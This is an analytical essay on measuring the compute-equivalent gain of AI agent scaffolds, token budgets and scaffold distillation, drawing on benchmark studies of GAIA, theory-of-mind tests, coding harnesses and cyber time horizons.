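The same model on the same questions can thus have a CEG of 630 or of almost 1. The assumed slope changes the CEG by a factor of 25 in the top row. How the fault is treated changes it by another factor of 5 to 25, and the choice of baseline scaffold has a larger effect than either.

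The Claude models come close to providing a curve of score against pre-training compute. With ReAct, the score rises by 24 points from Haiku to Opus. If that rise came entirely from R times more pre-training compute, a 28-point gain would have a CEG of R^1.14, which is 14 if R is 10 and 190 if R is 100. Anthropic hasn't published R, and the three models also span versions 4.5 to 4.7, so better training methods probably explain part of the rise. Whatever R is, Sonnet with plan and review beat Opus with ReAct by 19 points, so on these questions changing the scaffold and its tools raised the score more than moving up to the larger model.

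### Scaffolds written by stronger models

*AI4AI at Test-Time*, from August 2026, describes an experiment in which gains did shrink as the model improved. Researchers at Salesforce and the University of Illinois had strong models write scaffolds for two weaker ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash. The questions came from four benchmarks on what the people in a story believe, want or will do. Each strong model could test its scaffold on 195 questions with known answers before the researchers ran it on a hidden test set of 3,900.

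Five builders wrote scaffolds for both targets. On average, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 48.8% to 75.0%, and Gemini-3.5-flash from 76.1% to 87.1%.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With scaffold | Gemini-3.5-flash alone | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | 89% | 49% | 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | 73% | 82% | 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% | 70% | 75% | 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | 71% | 98% | 96% |

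Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, the only test where its starting score was as low as the weaker model's. On tests where it already scored well, the scaffolds tended to lower its score. Across builders, benchmarks and targets, the gain correlated with the room left for improvement (r = 0.75), but part of that correlation arises because both quantities are calculated from the starting score.

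Many of the scaffolds worked by answering questions with code and fixed rules instead of the model. On BigToM, code and rules answered about 94% of the questions on average. Scaffolds that answered more questions this way also tended to score higher (r = 0.72). One scaffold written by Opus 4.7 handled practically every question in code and scored 87.9%. It would score about the same with any model, so its gain would be 39 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 12 for Gemini-3.5-flash and nothing for a model that already scored 87.9% without it.

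A CEG would attribute to the target model work that the builder did in advance. Many scaffolded versions of GPT-5.4-mini beat plain GPT-5.4, which scored 61.9%. By the method of the 2023 survey, their CEG is therefore at least the ratio of the two models' training compute. But plain GPT-5.4 had neither the 195 solved questions nor a scaffold written for these benchmarks. A scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself added 17 to 22 points. Much of the gain therefore came from studying the test beforehand and did not require a stronger builder.

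The GAIA scaffolds contained no rules for particular questions, so the model still had to do all the work, and a better model could use a plan more effectively. Plan and review removed 28% of Haiku's ReAct errors at Level 2, 46% of Sonnet's and 63% of Opus's. In the Salesforce experiment the share was similar for both models, at 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini-3.5-flash. In both experiments, models with fewer errors had less room to improve, but Haiku had the most room on GAIA and still gained less than Opus. The CEG of a scaffold that replaces the model's work should fall as models improve, while the CEG of one that organises the work may rise until scores approach the maximum.

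### Commercial coding scaffolds

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex over METR's own scaffolds, even though companies put much of their engineering into such coding scaffolds. METR compared the time horizons models reached in each scaffold, then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct, a simple loop, in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, which generates and rates several possible actions before each step, in only 14.5%.

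METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens because Claude Code's score was still rising at the original limit of 8 million. The horizon barely changed. This fits METR's March 2024 test, in which a better scaffold produced no statistically significant gain. However, people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though no user was present.

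Small differences between scaffolds can also be noise, because an agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the simple mini-SWE-agent, then reran them unchanged. Switching scaffolds changed about as many task outcomes as a rerun did. Where there was enough data to put an upper limit on the difference in pass rate, that limit was 2 to 5 points. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

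*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three open models on 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. If agents solve about half the tasks, success rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between models and 3 between scaffolds.

A 5-point difference corresponds to a CEG of 3.2 at a slope of 10 points per OOM, and 1.8 at 20 points per OOM. So for most of these models, replacing one working general-purpose coding scaffold with another is probably worth less than a factor of about 3 in pre-training compute. This limit doesn't apply to the gain from using a scaffold rather than none, since a bare model would fail most of these tasks.

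Scaffolds differ much more in token use and cost than in pass rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), from Sentient Labs, measured a 40-fold range in tokens per solved task across three scaffolds and two models, with pass rates within 8 points of each other. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, gave seven scaffolds the same short job on an online code repository. Two minimal scaffolds completed it at a cost 5 to 28 times lower than the others. One small model completed the job in every scaffold, but its cost varied 139-fold.

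A CEG leaves out such savings, although for a heavily used product they might be worth more than a small gain in accuracy.

### Larger token budgets

Most of the scaffold comparisons fixed the agent's budget and varied the program around the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead kept the program fixed and varied the token budget. It found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. The improvement was about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, though one of those tests stopped at 5 million tokens.

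These seem to be relative increases, judging by the technical paper. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same tenfold increase added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, an improvement of about 23% on the score at 1 million tokens. The researchers tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ReAct-style scaffold. When the context filled up, the model summarised its earlier steps and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it received feedback on whether each one was right.

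The next table shows how much the scores rose above those at the budgets other evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical limit, in tokens | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
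| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small coding gains are compatible with the 25% improvement because they are measured from much higher starting budgets. Most of the benefit on SWE-Bench Pro comes before 16 million tokens. The FrontierMath results are less certain because the test had only twelve problems.

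McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model could not identify the correct one. Like pass@k, this scoring rule assumes a perfect verifier. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

Token budgets had a very large effect on hacking tasks, where an agent can check its own work by trying out an exploit. AISI estimates that the best current models' time horizon at 80% success rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that in a separate test by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon at 50% success rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from 2 to 10 million tokens.

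Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew roughly in proportion to the time humans took, or somewhat more slowly. If tokens were the only constraint, a 20 times larger budget should have allowed tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon rose only sevenfold, so the models' ability must also have limited them on many tasks.

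AISI says it capped runs at 2.5 million tokens because models otherwise solved so many of its tasks that it could no longer calculate a horizon. It reports that runs with a larger budget of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average.

Newer models gained more from larger budgets. For models released over the past year, the trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues attribute progress between generations mainly to solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less to using fewer tokens. The advantage applies to long runs, since splitting the same total budget among ten separate attempts helped newer models less than older ones and made three of the newest do worse on FrontierMath.

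*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that their performance plateaued in longer runs. Parallel attempts were of limited value because the agents often failed to pick out their correct answers. But the study excluded methods that compress the context, which AISI's agents relied on to keep going, so both results may be right.

### How the budget changes a scaffold's CEG

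An elaborate scaffold may mainly help an agent use a small token budget well. If so, a simple scaffold can catch up as the budget grows, and the elaborate scaffold's CEG falls even though neither scaffold has changed. In the made-up example below, the baseline curve rises by 15 points for every tenfold increase in pre-training compute. For every tenfold increase in tokens, the simple scaffold gains 20 points and the elaborate one gains 10.

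| Tokens per task | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | CEG of the elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 45% | 10 |
| 10 million | 50% | 55% | 2.2 |
| 100 million | 70% | 65% | 0.5 |

At 1 million tokens, the simple scaffold would need a model with ten times the pre-training compute to match the elaborate scaffold. The simple scaffold could also catch up by using 5.6 times as many tokens, which would be much cheaper for anyone with only a few tasks. The equal-budget rule determines when the extra tokens stop being cheaper for a widely used product.

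Both scaffolds therefore need the same token limit. If the elaborate scaffold ran with 10 million tokens and the simple one with 1 million, the apparent gain would be 25 points and the apparent CEG 46, but the larger budget alone could account for 20 of the 25 points.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of a coding scaffold under different limits on how much text the model could see at once. With a window of about 20,000 tokens, the improved configuration raised the average share of required tests that the agent fixed from 28% to 49%, and the number of fully solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, the two configurations performed about equally well on two of three benchmarks. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) calculated from the 20,000-token test would therefore mostly measure how well the scaffold handles a small window.

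The baseline curve is also steeper at a higher token limit if models with more pre-training compute make better use of extra tokens. Suppose it rises by 10 points per OOM at 1 million tokens and by 20 at 10 million. A scaffold that adds 10 points at both limits then has a CEG of 10 at the lower limit and 3.2 at the higher one. AISI's results make a steeper curve plausible, but they come from comparing newer models with older ones, which differ in training methods as well as compute.

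### Training a scaffold into a model

If developers could train a model to do without a scaffold what it does with one, users would get the gain without paying for the extra calls. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They recorded a model working inside a scaffold, trained a student model on the records, and had the student try to solve the problems alone.

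The first tests used very small models, with about 680,000 parameters, on two tasks. One was writing correctly nested brackets, and the other was solving Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes a box to a target. In one scaffold, a verifier estimates the chance of success before and after each step and may undo the step. The probability of undoing it is one minus the ratio of the later estimate to the earlier one, subject to a small minimum. A step that cuts the chance of success from 80% to 20% therefore has a 75% chance of being undone. A second scaffold uses the model to narrow down the moves in a systematic search.

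Students of the same size as the original model fell well short of the scaffolded system. More records, longer training and different mixtures of data made little difference. Three other changes did help:

- Larger students, up to 11.5 million parameters, matched the scaffolded system and eventually beat it.
- A student of the original size could learn a simpler scaffold that just deletes a fixed number of tokens after an error and tries again, at least on problems like those in its training data.
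- On an arithmetic task, a student that wrote out a longer chain of reasoning caught up with a scaffolded model that used a shorter one.

Gai and colleagues explain the gap with the problem of deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. Inside a scaffold, the model only has to determine whether two given points are directly linked. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached, uses the model to find their neighbours, and repeats until it finds the destination or runs out of points. A student model without the scaffold has to work out the answer from the whole network, but a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory (that the class NL is not contained in TC⁰), no such model of practical size can solve every case, even with a short chain of thought.

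The proof covers the hardest cases and doesn't establish how large the gap will be on ordinary tasks. The best evidence comes from competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The scaffold uses some model calls to propose solutions and others to combine them into better ones. With 85 calls it solved 43.6% of the problems, while a student of the same size levelled off near 36%. Training more of the student's parameters added only 2.2 points, but a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

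In this case a scaffold substituted for a roughly 2.4-fold increase in parameters. That corresponds to 2.4 times the pre-training compute if both models saw the same amount of text, or 5.5 times if developers had trained both compute-optimally. Neither figure is a proper CEG, because the larger model had also trained on the scaffold's records, and a larger model without that training might have scored differently. The scaffolded model also used about 36 times as much inference compute per problem as the larger model, if every call was as long as the larger model's answer.

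A scaffold's CEG thus can't simply be carried over to a model of the same size trained on the scaffold's output. Part of the gain may depend on continuing to make the repeated calls. The barrier is weaker for models that reason at length, since longer chains of thought closed the gap in the arithmetic experiment. As developers train models to reason for longer, some unchanged scaffolds could lose much of their CEG.
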